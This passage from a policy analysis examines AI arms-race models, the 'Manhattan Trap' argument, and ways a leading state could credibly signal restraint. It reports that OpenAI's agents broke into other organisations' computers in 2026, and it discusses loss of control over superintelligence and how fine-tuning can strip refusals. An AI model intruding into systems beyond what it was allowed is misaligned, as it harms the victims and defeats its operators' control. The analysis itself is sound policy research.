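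Sabotage by cyberattack may have become easier, judging by the British tests of OpenAI's models, though AI companies can use the same models to defend themselves. Rivals could disrupt AI projects without missiles if attackers keep the advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning becomes more relevant if defenders gain it.

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing began to discuss a hotline for AI incidents. MAIM's supporters want this kind of communication, but it would be just as useful to governments that never intended to sabotage anything. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that AI systems might themselves become attackers, leaving the victim unsure whom to blame. OpenAI's agents became attackers the following year. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing could mistake the intrusion for deliberate sabotage and would need a quick way to ask Washington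 what had happened.

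## How does belief in a decisive prize change an arms race?

A state that fears a rival's monopoly can also try to win the race itself. To go faster, it might skip safety tests, supervise its AI less or put an untried system to military use. A serious mistake could harm every country. In the main mathematical models of this choice between speed and safety, states take more risks when they expect losing to be worse.

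### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other teams never finish.

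A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how bad it is for another team to win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose there are two teams, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each knows both numbers. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level of 0.69. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety, S, until the laggard no longer wants to overtake it. To overtake, the laggard would have to set its safety just below S − 0.3, so it could expect a payoff of just under S − 0.3. If it let the leader win, it could expect (1 − e)S. It prefers to lose if

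S − 0.3 ≤ (1 − e)S, which means S ≤ 0.3/e.

When e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. When e is 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance rises to 70 per cent. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1, so a high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. They then compare three situations:

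- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e.

In each case, a result above 1 means complete safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

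| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, since the model simply assumes that a team with no safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability and each team has less chance of winning safely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

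Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't discover that it is weak or nearly tied. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were nearly that ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about their own progress. Enmity partly determines whether they should also know about their rivals' progress. In the table, openness is safer than secrecy when µ is 1 and e is 0.5, but more dangerous when µ is 2 and e is 1. Kreps's case for an open race is therefore weaker if governments think losing would be a catastrophe.

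### What the prize is worth

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity (e) can be high either because the states are bitter rivals or because the technology may give the winner great power over the loser. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to risk a disaster over a slightly better fighter jet. But if the winner would gain a permanent monopoly, e could be close to 1.

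A temporary monopoly is worth much less than a permanent one. Suppose a government values each year 3 per cent less than the year before. The first four years, the length of the American atomic monopoly, then make up about 11 per cent of the value of its whole future. If the loser had nothing during those years but recovered completely afterwards, e would be about 0.11. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 1, the chance of disaster would be about 11 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for a permanent monopoly. But a winner might use the four years to make its monopoly permanent, and a rival that expected this would race as if the monopoly were permanent from the start.

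A state's credence in the prize works in the same way. Suppose that losing the race means an e of 0.2 if AI brings only ordinary advantages and 1 if it brings a permanent monopoly. A state that gives the monopoly a probability q then acts as if e were 0.2 + 0.8q. For two such states, with µ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Credence in a monopoly | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
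|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 0% | 48% | 25% |
| 25% | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When both states know how they compare, a credence of only 10 per cent raises the risk by about a third.

The two states may also disagree about the size of the prize. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.3/e, where e is the laggard's enmity. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, because the leader only has to make overtaking unattractive to the laggard. So if the United States was ahead and knew that China thought the prize was small, it could take its time, however large it thought the prize was. But if American speeches convinced China that the winner would rule the world, American developers would have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

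*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point using the theory of investment. A firm normally benefits from delaying a costly, irreversible project if it might learn more in the meantime, but the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The paper assumes that the winner takes everything and the loser's sovereignty ends. A state that saw this loss as infinite would give up almost any safety precaution to go faster, but a state that expected a smaller or shorter loss would still have reason to wait.

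### How far behind is the laggard?

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make a single choice, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up in each period. At any time, it can deploy a version of the technology up to its level. More capable versions give it a better chance of winning but carry a higher risk of disaster, unless it has reached the top level, where the technology is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. As in the older model, a disaster is worse than losing.

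A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning with what it has, or doesn't much mind losing. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A capable laggard that badly wants to win will instead gamble on a version it doesn't fully understand. The race becomes less dangerous if this laggard catches up, because it can then deploy an equally capable version more safely.

Belief in a monopoly raises enmity (e), so it should do the most harm in a country that is behind but could still win. China, whose models are three or four months behind, fits that description better than Russia does. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they think reducing enmity may be better.

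*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If winning is very valuable, the bargain works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

Safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, both hold back. Reducing that chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall risk, because both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. Further safety improvements would then lower the risk again.

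These results assume that each state knows the other's level and that both learn at the same rate. When the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so real states might do worse.

People in experiments also seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more but made a later setback more likely. How often they chose the unsafe move did not detectably depend on their general attitude to risk or on whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60 or 90 per cent, although the researchers had expected both to matter.

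In a later analysis of the data, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. This supports the idea that laggards take risks out of desperation, but only weakly, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the prize, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

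### How surely does a lead win?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one state's score is higher than the other's by g, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−mg)),

where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 82 per cent when m is 5, and 95 per cent when m is 10.

For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the model gives a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. When e is 1, the chance of disaster is zero if m is 2, 50 per cent if m is 4 and 80 per cent if m is 10. States may therefore cut corners because they expect the winner to gain a great deal, or because they expect even a small lead to decide the race. A forecast of an intelligence explosion encourages both expectations.

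Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. With µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, a race in which both states know each other's capabilities is safer than a secret one if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is higher. Two states that find they are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety when a small lead is decisive, but they gain little by doing so when luck matters a lot.

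The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when a state wrongly thinks it is behind. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable Soviet information might have prevented the race, though the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

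Better information can start a race too. The United States gave its satellite programme a higher priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear bombs in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since other differences between them could explain what happened.

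A race can also become more decisive as scientists learn more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on a bomb it expected to work. Some physicists on the project worried until the first test in 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, even though the project's calculations had shown that this was very unlikely.

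Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid AI progress could cause needless risk-taking, because experts still expected human-level AI to take decades. Several forecasters now expect it within a year or two. If they are right, short timelines are no longer hype, but governments that hurry could still overestimate how likely an early lead is to win. Even a government that doesn't see the race as decisive might cut corners because it thinks its rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that possibility for future work.

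More recent models don't settle whether secrecy helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but they don't if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, because neither firm can be sure that the other is also holding back.

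### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for a race assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, care most about their own survival and know what superintelligence could do. If these assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race creates three dangers.

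The first danger is war, since rivals that expect to lose their independence may attack the leader's project. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the threat, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals expected to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman reject all three possibilities. Rivals that didn't understand the threat wouldn't be racing, so the leader would have no need to race either. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. And if rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

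A state could also lose control of its superintelligence. An AI able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner. To stay ahead of rivals' AI, it would have to improve extremely quickly, so its developers would have little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the state kept control, it might not remain a democracy. The few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign enemies. A fast, secret project would also make it harder to hold them to account.

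Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did. They give example payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

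A great deal depends on how much a state would gain by winning alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats that gain as a variable. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Suppose two equal states have paused, and either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent by racing alone. Each values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a disaster at 0. If the winner's safety decides whether there is a disaster, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, the expected value of racing alone is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − W), or 0.88 − 0.2W. The expected value of continuing the pause is 1 − 0.5W, so a state does better by breaking it if W is above 0.4. If the other state is already racing, a state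 does better by joining in once W is above about 0.12.

Suppose the loser of the race would lose everything if the winner gained a monopoly on power, and nothing otherwise. W is then the probability a state assigns to that monopoly. If W is below 12 per cent, neither state would race. Between 12 and 40 per cent, each would race only if the other did, as Katzke and Futerman expect. Above 40 per cent, both would race even though both would prefer a pause.

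Katzke and Futerman could answer that a 15 per cent risk is too low for a race to superintelligence. In the example, a state would keep to a mutual pause if racing carried more than a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster, even if it were certain that the winner would take everything. Their conclusion holds only if racing is very dangerous or the winner would take less than everything. They argue that the danger rises with the prize, but they take no position on how likely a state is to lose control.

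Their argument has several assumptions, and the case for racing changes if any one of them is wrong:

| Assumption dropped | Case for racing | Main dangers left |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence brings a decisive advantage | Much weaker, because a loser keeps its nuclear deterrent | Accidents, and war if rivals still believe in the advantage |
| Rivals know about the advantage | Weaker now, but strong if they may find out later | Loss of control, concentration of power at home |
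| States care most about survival | Strong for a leader who wants to dominate | All three |
| Nobody can hide a project | Stronger | Loss of control, concentration of power at home |
| Superintelligence is hard to control | Stronger | War, concentration of power at home |
| A few people would control it | Stronger, because victory would threaten democracy less | War, loss of control |

The second row describes the most serious problem for the argument. Katzke and Futerman treat rivals as either aware of the threat or not, but awareness can change during a race. A leading state that shared Aschenbrenner's view that China will eventually become aware of the threat might want to get far ahead before then. It would have to do so quietly, since talking about an all-important race would alert its rivals early.

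### The case for racing

The case for racing is strongest if rivals will keep going whatever the leader does. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. But if building it also carried a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent and the government should hold back.

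Now suppose the rival is certain to race. It has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the leader stops and a 30 per cent chance if the leader continues. Stopping costs the leader 0.8e on average. Continuing costs 0.3e + 0.7d, where d is the chance that the leader's own AI causes a disaster if it wins. Continuing is better if

d < 5e/7.

If losing would be as bad as a disaster, the leader should accept up to a 71 per cent chance of causing one. If losing would be half as bad, the limit is 36 per cent, and if it would be a tenth as bad, about 7 per cent. The example also assumes that the rival's AI would be safe. If the rival's AI might cause a disaster too, the leader has more reason to race, but the rival can reason the same way.

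Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials will reason like this and accept a double-digit risk of losing control, just as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

Some supporters of racing also think a lead would keep the peace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the idea, traces it to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. The reasoning is that a much stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish to start a war. This argument is more convincing once the leader is dominant than while its rivals can still stop it.

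A lead could also make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When both teams know their capabilities, a leader whose advantage is greater than the laggard's enmity doesn't have to skip any safety precautions. But racing to build that lead may use up the time the leader hoped to spend on safety.

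In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the plan would work, because it requires China not to attack, and then either to accept American terms or to let the United States overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safer.

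An AI race could allow a rival to overtake the United States, start a war, or lead humans to lose control of AI. The first risk challenges the assumption that America would win. If American talk of a race provoked China into a much larger effort, the United States could fall behind as a result.

Losing control becomes more likely as more developers take part, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

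They recommend sharing safety research, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since a partial improvement in safety might persuade both sides to deploy AI they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. But information that helped a state control AI it was going to deploy anyway would make everyone safer.

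Whether to race therefore depends largely on what the rival would do if the leader slowed down. Racing is more attractive if the rival is sure to continue, especially if the leader has a good chance of keeping control and losing would be permanent. The Manhattan Trap's argument against racing is more convincing if the rival would also slow down or is likely to attack. China's policies don't look like a crash programme for superintelligence, so for now the United States has better reason to test whether restraint would work than to assume it wouldn't.

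### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but American AI companies also race one another, and a government that wanted to slow down would have to restrain them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. A race between countries could therefore become more dangerous even if their leaders' beliefs stayed the same.

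The three main race models also leave out preventive attacks, sabotage and theft. If a rival could steal the leader's AI, the leader would gain less by hurrying, but it might use its AI sooner, before the rival could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the states in their model can't choose how much to spend or whether to compete at all, although most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. A government with little chance of winning might do better to spend its money protecting its submarines and missile launchers.

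In these models, a disaster is a single event that ends the race. Real accidents may be smaller, like those in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. Such an accident could persuade a government that AI is too dangerous to rush, but also that AI is more powerful than it had thought and that losing the race would therefore be worse.

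## Can a leading state convince rivals that it will not use its advantage?

A state that expected to pull far ahead in AI could promise never to use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They call this policy restraint, and the act it rules out "trampling". They think restraint could lower the risk of preventive attack enough to deserve comparison with the alternatives, but they don't assume that a decisive advantage is possible or that restraint is the best way to avoid a war over one.

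### Why a promise is hard to believe

If a state gained a monopoly on power, nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Patell and Guest describe two problems this creates.

The power-shift problem is that the gains from domination may be far larger than any penalty that looks serious today. A $100 billion fine would hurt the United States now, but it would matter much less if AI had made the US economy ten times as large. Past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of future restraint, because the state behaved well when others could still retaliate.

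The type-shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and the next one may want something else. Or the same president might grow more ambitious once domination is within reach. No government has held that much power before, so rivals have no record to judge from and may assume the worst.

In Patell and Guest's formal model, a rival can tolerate the chance of such a change only if

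p ≤ c / V,

where p is the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gets its monopoly, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the leader dominated it. If the war would cost 20 and domination 100, p can be at most 20 per cent. Suppose each American presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. Over two elections the chance is 19 per cent, and the rival waits. Over three it is 27 per cent, and the rival attacks now, even if it is sure that the present government means what it says.

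The formula assumes that an aggressive government would exploit its monopoly whatever its predecessor had promised. A large enough penalty might stop that government too, so whether a state can convince its rivals depends heavily on what penalties it can impose on itself.

### Four ways to back a promise

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when the state pays and whether its later actions can spare it the cost. Fearon had described sunk costs and tying hands in 1997, and Quek added the other two. Patell and Guest apply all four to restraint:

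| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise spare it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Vowing in public to respect rivals' sovereignty, at the risk of its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Paying for research into AI that respects sovereignty |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Committing to fund that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Depositing assets with a third party, which returns them if the state keeps its word |

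Suppose a leading state values war at −20 and peace without domination at 0. It values domination at 100 if it is aggressive and at 0 if it is restrained. Its rival can't tell which type it is and will attack unless the leader sends a signal.

If sending the signal has a sunk cost of 15, a restrained leader sends it, because losing 15 is better than losing 20 in a war. An aggressive leader also sends it, then dominates its rival for a net gain of 85. Because both leaders send the same signal, the rival cannot use it to tell them apart.

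A more expensive signal makes the leader less convincing. A restrained leader would pay at most 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because the payment saves it from the war and lets it win 100 later. A state that spent 50 on such a signal would therefore give its rival reason to think it was aggressive. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the leader owes them whether or not it uses its advantage.

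A leader can be deterred from dominating its rival by a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its promise. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader. With a deposit of 60, it still gains 40 by breaking its promise. With a deposit of 100 it gains nothing, and with a larger one it does better to keep its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands and reducible costs both work once the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival still doesn't know whether the leader is aggressive, but either kind of leader would hold back.

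The deposit has to be larger if the leader might avoid losing it. If the chance of losing it were only even, deterring an aggressive leader would require a deposit of 200. If economic growth also reduced the deposit's value to the leader to a tenth by the time it had its monopoly, the deposit would have to be worth 2,000 today. No government is likely to hand over 20 times what it could gain from ruling its rivals.

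A deposit could reveal the leader's intentions if an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than hold back and risk its rival building a monopoly of its own. Such a leader would refuse any deposit large enough to bind it, which in the example means at least 120. The rival would learn from the refusal that the leader was aggressive, but the two would then be at war.

Public promises are much weaker than the deposits in these examples. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country had gained from it. Other governments could refuse to trust the United States again, but it would no longer need their trust. Patell and Guest think the country would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt this would be enough to deter it.

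Quek tested the four signals in 2017 on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. All four made the threat more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did when the costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits. But the participants were judging a threat, which a state backs by reducing what it would lose in a war. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy moved American families out of the base at Guantanamo. The participants did not have to decide whether to trust a country that was about to become all-powerful.

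### Laws and appointments

Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and make it harder for a president to attack without Congress.

American law currently gives presidents a lot of freedom to use force. Under the War Powers Resolution, they can begin limited military action, report it within 48 hours and continue for up to 60 days without approval from Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the limit didn't apply to its air strikes on Libya because they didn't count as "hostilities". A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress before a "significant armed conflict", but it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and would last more than a week. That definition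 might exclude an AI-directed strike that disabled a rival's missiles in an afternoon without involving any soldiers.

Covert action is an even larger gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes delay telling anyone in Congress until after the operation has begun. Tighter rules would make a surprise attack harder to order and more damaging to the president who ordered it, but they would do little if Congress also wanted the attack.

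Such reforms could also alarm the rival they were meant to calm. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, officials in Beijing might conclude that those weapons were coming. Suppose they raised their estimate of the chance of an American monopoly from 25 to 40 per cent, but lowered their estimate of the chance that Washington would exploit one from 60 to 40 per cent. The overall risk they perceived would rise from 15 to 16 per cent. Patell and Guest expect the reassurance to outweigh the alarm, because new rules are only weak evidence that the United States is close to a decisive advantage.

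### Taking away the option

A more ambitious approach would make it impossible for the leading state to trample its rivals, or impose a penalty for doing so that no later president could cancel. Patell and Guest examine several such proposals and consider most of them speculative.

A leading state could try to reassure rivals by building AI that refuses to help attack them. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how they want an AI to behave. A specification could tell the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help plan a disarming strike. Rivals would have to verify that every powerful American AI followed this rule and that no secret ones existed. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove them with a little further training. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that the model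 in use was still the one they had examined.

The AI could also help build a successor without the rule. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked it. The rule, and any mistake in it, would then be very hard to remove. If the developers later found that their AI had dangerous goals, they might be unable to correct them.

The rule would also be hard to write. Patell and Guest cite the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 as one of several American pledges to respect sovereignty. In it, the United States acknowledged, but did not endorse, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. China could argue that an AI that respected Chinese sovereignty should refuse to help defend Taiwan.

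**Hardware limits.** Mechanisms built into AI chips could stop the chips from running models with forbidden abilities. In 2025 the engineers proposing these mechanisms thought that developing them might take several years. A rival would have to check that the mechanisms worked, that nobody had tampered with them, and that the United States had no large stock of chips without them. The United States could still use permitted AI for general research and apply the results to weapons. For example, a model with no military skills might help to invent a better underwater sensor.

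The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This is a reducible cost that the United States could leave in place indefinitely, whereas with an ordinary deposit it could wait until it got its money back and then attack.

Rivals would need to know how much computing power remained in the United States and whether the host would impose the penalty. A leader could evade the penalty by building replacement chips at home or by capturing the site, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. To keep growth from eroding the deposit's value, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

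In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that allow only defensive use, such as a missile that can fire only after an enemy has struck. Rivals would have to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal. An operator might evade the limits by feeding the weapon false evidence of an attack. An enemy might also hide a real attack so that the weapon stayed locked.

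A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because the shutdown depends only on the missile's location. But even a purely defensive weapon can support a first strike. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles would comply with a ban on offensive use, yet it could protect an attacker from retaliation with the victim's remaining missiles. Limits on offensive weapons would therefore have to come with limits on missile defence, or with better protection for the rival's nuclear forces.

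**Automatic penalties.** A device could cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. It would need sensors that both sides trusted and a design that the United States couldn't secretly disable. An American government might jam the sensors or build spare data centres outside the system. A rival might forge evidence of an American attack to shut down American computers just before launching its own attack. A more severe penalty would make such a false alarm more dangerous.

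The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a milder automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The sanctions returned automatically in September 2025, but governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

All five proposals would need far more inspection than rivals now allow. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors looking for military uses would also see commercial secrets and military weaknesses. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by giving it distinct hardware or technical markers. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. Distinct hardware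 or markers could help a rival count American military systems, but they wouldn't reveal whether a civilian laboratory was secretly designing weapons.

### How much reassurance is enough?

A rival that was certain of both an American monopoly and American hostility would probably find none of this enough. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that a monopoly is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy anybody.

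The attack rule shows how much these doubts help. Suppose an attack would work 90 per cent of the time and cost the rival a tenth of everything it values. The rival then attacks if its credence in a monopoly, multiplied by the chance that the leader would exploit one, is above about 11 per cent. If it starts out thinking that chance is 60 per cent, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence it needs:

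| Rival's credence in a monopoly | Highest chance of exploitation it will tolerate | How much likelier the evidence must be from a restrained leader than from an aggressive one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 12 times |
| 50% | 22% | 5 times |
| 25% | 44% | 2 times |
| 15% | 74% | No evidence needed |

A few laws and years of steady diplomacy might be twice as likely from a restrained leader as from an aggressive one. It is hard to imagine them being 12 times as likely, since an aggressive leader could copy most of them.

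Restraint also needs to last only as long as the advantage does. A rival that expects to catch up within eight years has to worry about only two American presidential elections. In the earlier example, this determined whether the rival waited or attacked. Patell and Guest suggest that a promise could be useful even if it only gave states time to negotiate or restore a balance of power.

But a single frightening demonstration could raise the rival's credence from 25 per cent to nearly 100, and the leader would then need to offer far stronger guarantees at very short notice. Placing chips abroad and setting up trusted sensors takes years, so a government would have to start while these measures still seemed unnecessary.

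In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr asks for less because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. He wants the United States to promise not to attack Chinese AI, be open about its policy, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. He accepts that promises alone can't solve the problem because there is too little trust, but he sees them as a base for further measures. Frelinger and Mueller rely on resilience, which doesn't require either side to trust the other, and they recommend it however AGI develops.

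Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more investment in the American economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons, and that a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. A smaller American military presence near China might reassure Beijing about the present, but it would not bind a later American government that had a monopoly. Lonergan and Jensen also favour lighter regulation and faster construction of AI infrastructure, which could bring a monopoly closer if one is possible.

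### Sharing AI or giving it up

The leader could avoid gaining a monopoly instead of promising not to use one. It might share its AI so that no large gap opens, or agree with its rivals that nobody will build superintelligence.

Sharing could mean joint projects between American and Chinese companies, or access to each other's models. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, notes that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing if it expected America's allies to act as a moderating influence. But a state that shares its technology can later stop. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. A rival would still have to worry that the leader was keeping its best model for itself.

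In the 1980s, President Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that he couldn't take the idea seriously because the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. Chinese officials could answer a similar offer today by pointing to American export controls on chips.

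An agreement not to build superintelligence would also address the fear that an AI will escape its owners' control, which a leading state's restraint would not. But the agreement would need the same proof that nobody was running a secret project, and somebody would have to enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, including narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. The paper argues that stating the consequences clearly makes them a better deterrent, and that clear limits make the actions harder to misuse. States would still face the threat of attack, but for breaking a rule that every member had accepted.

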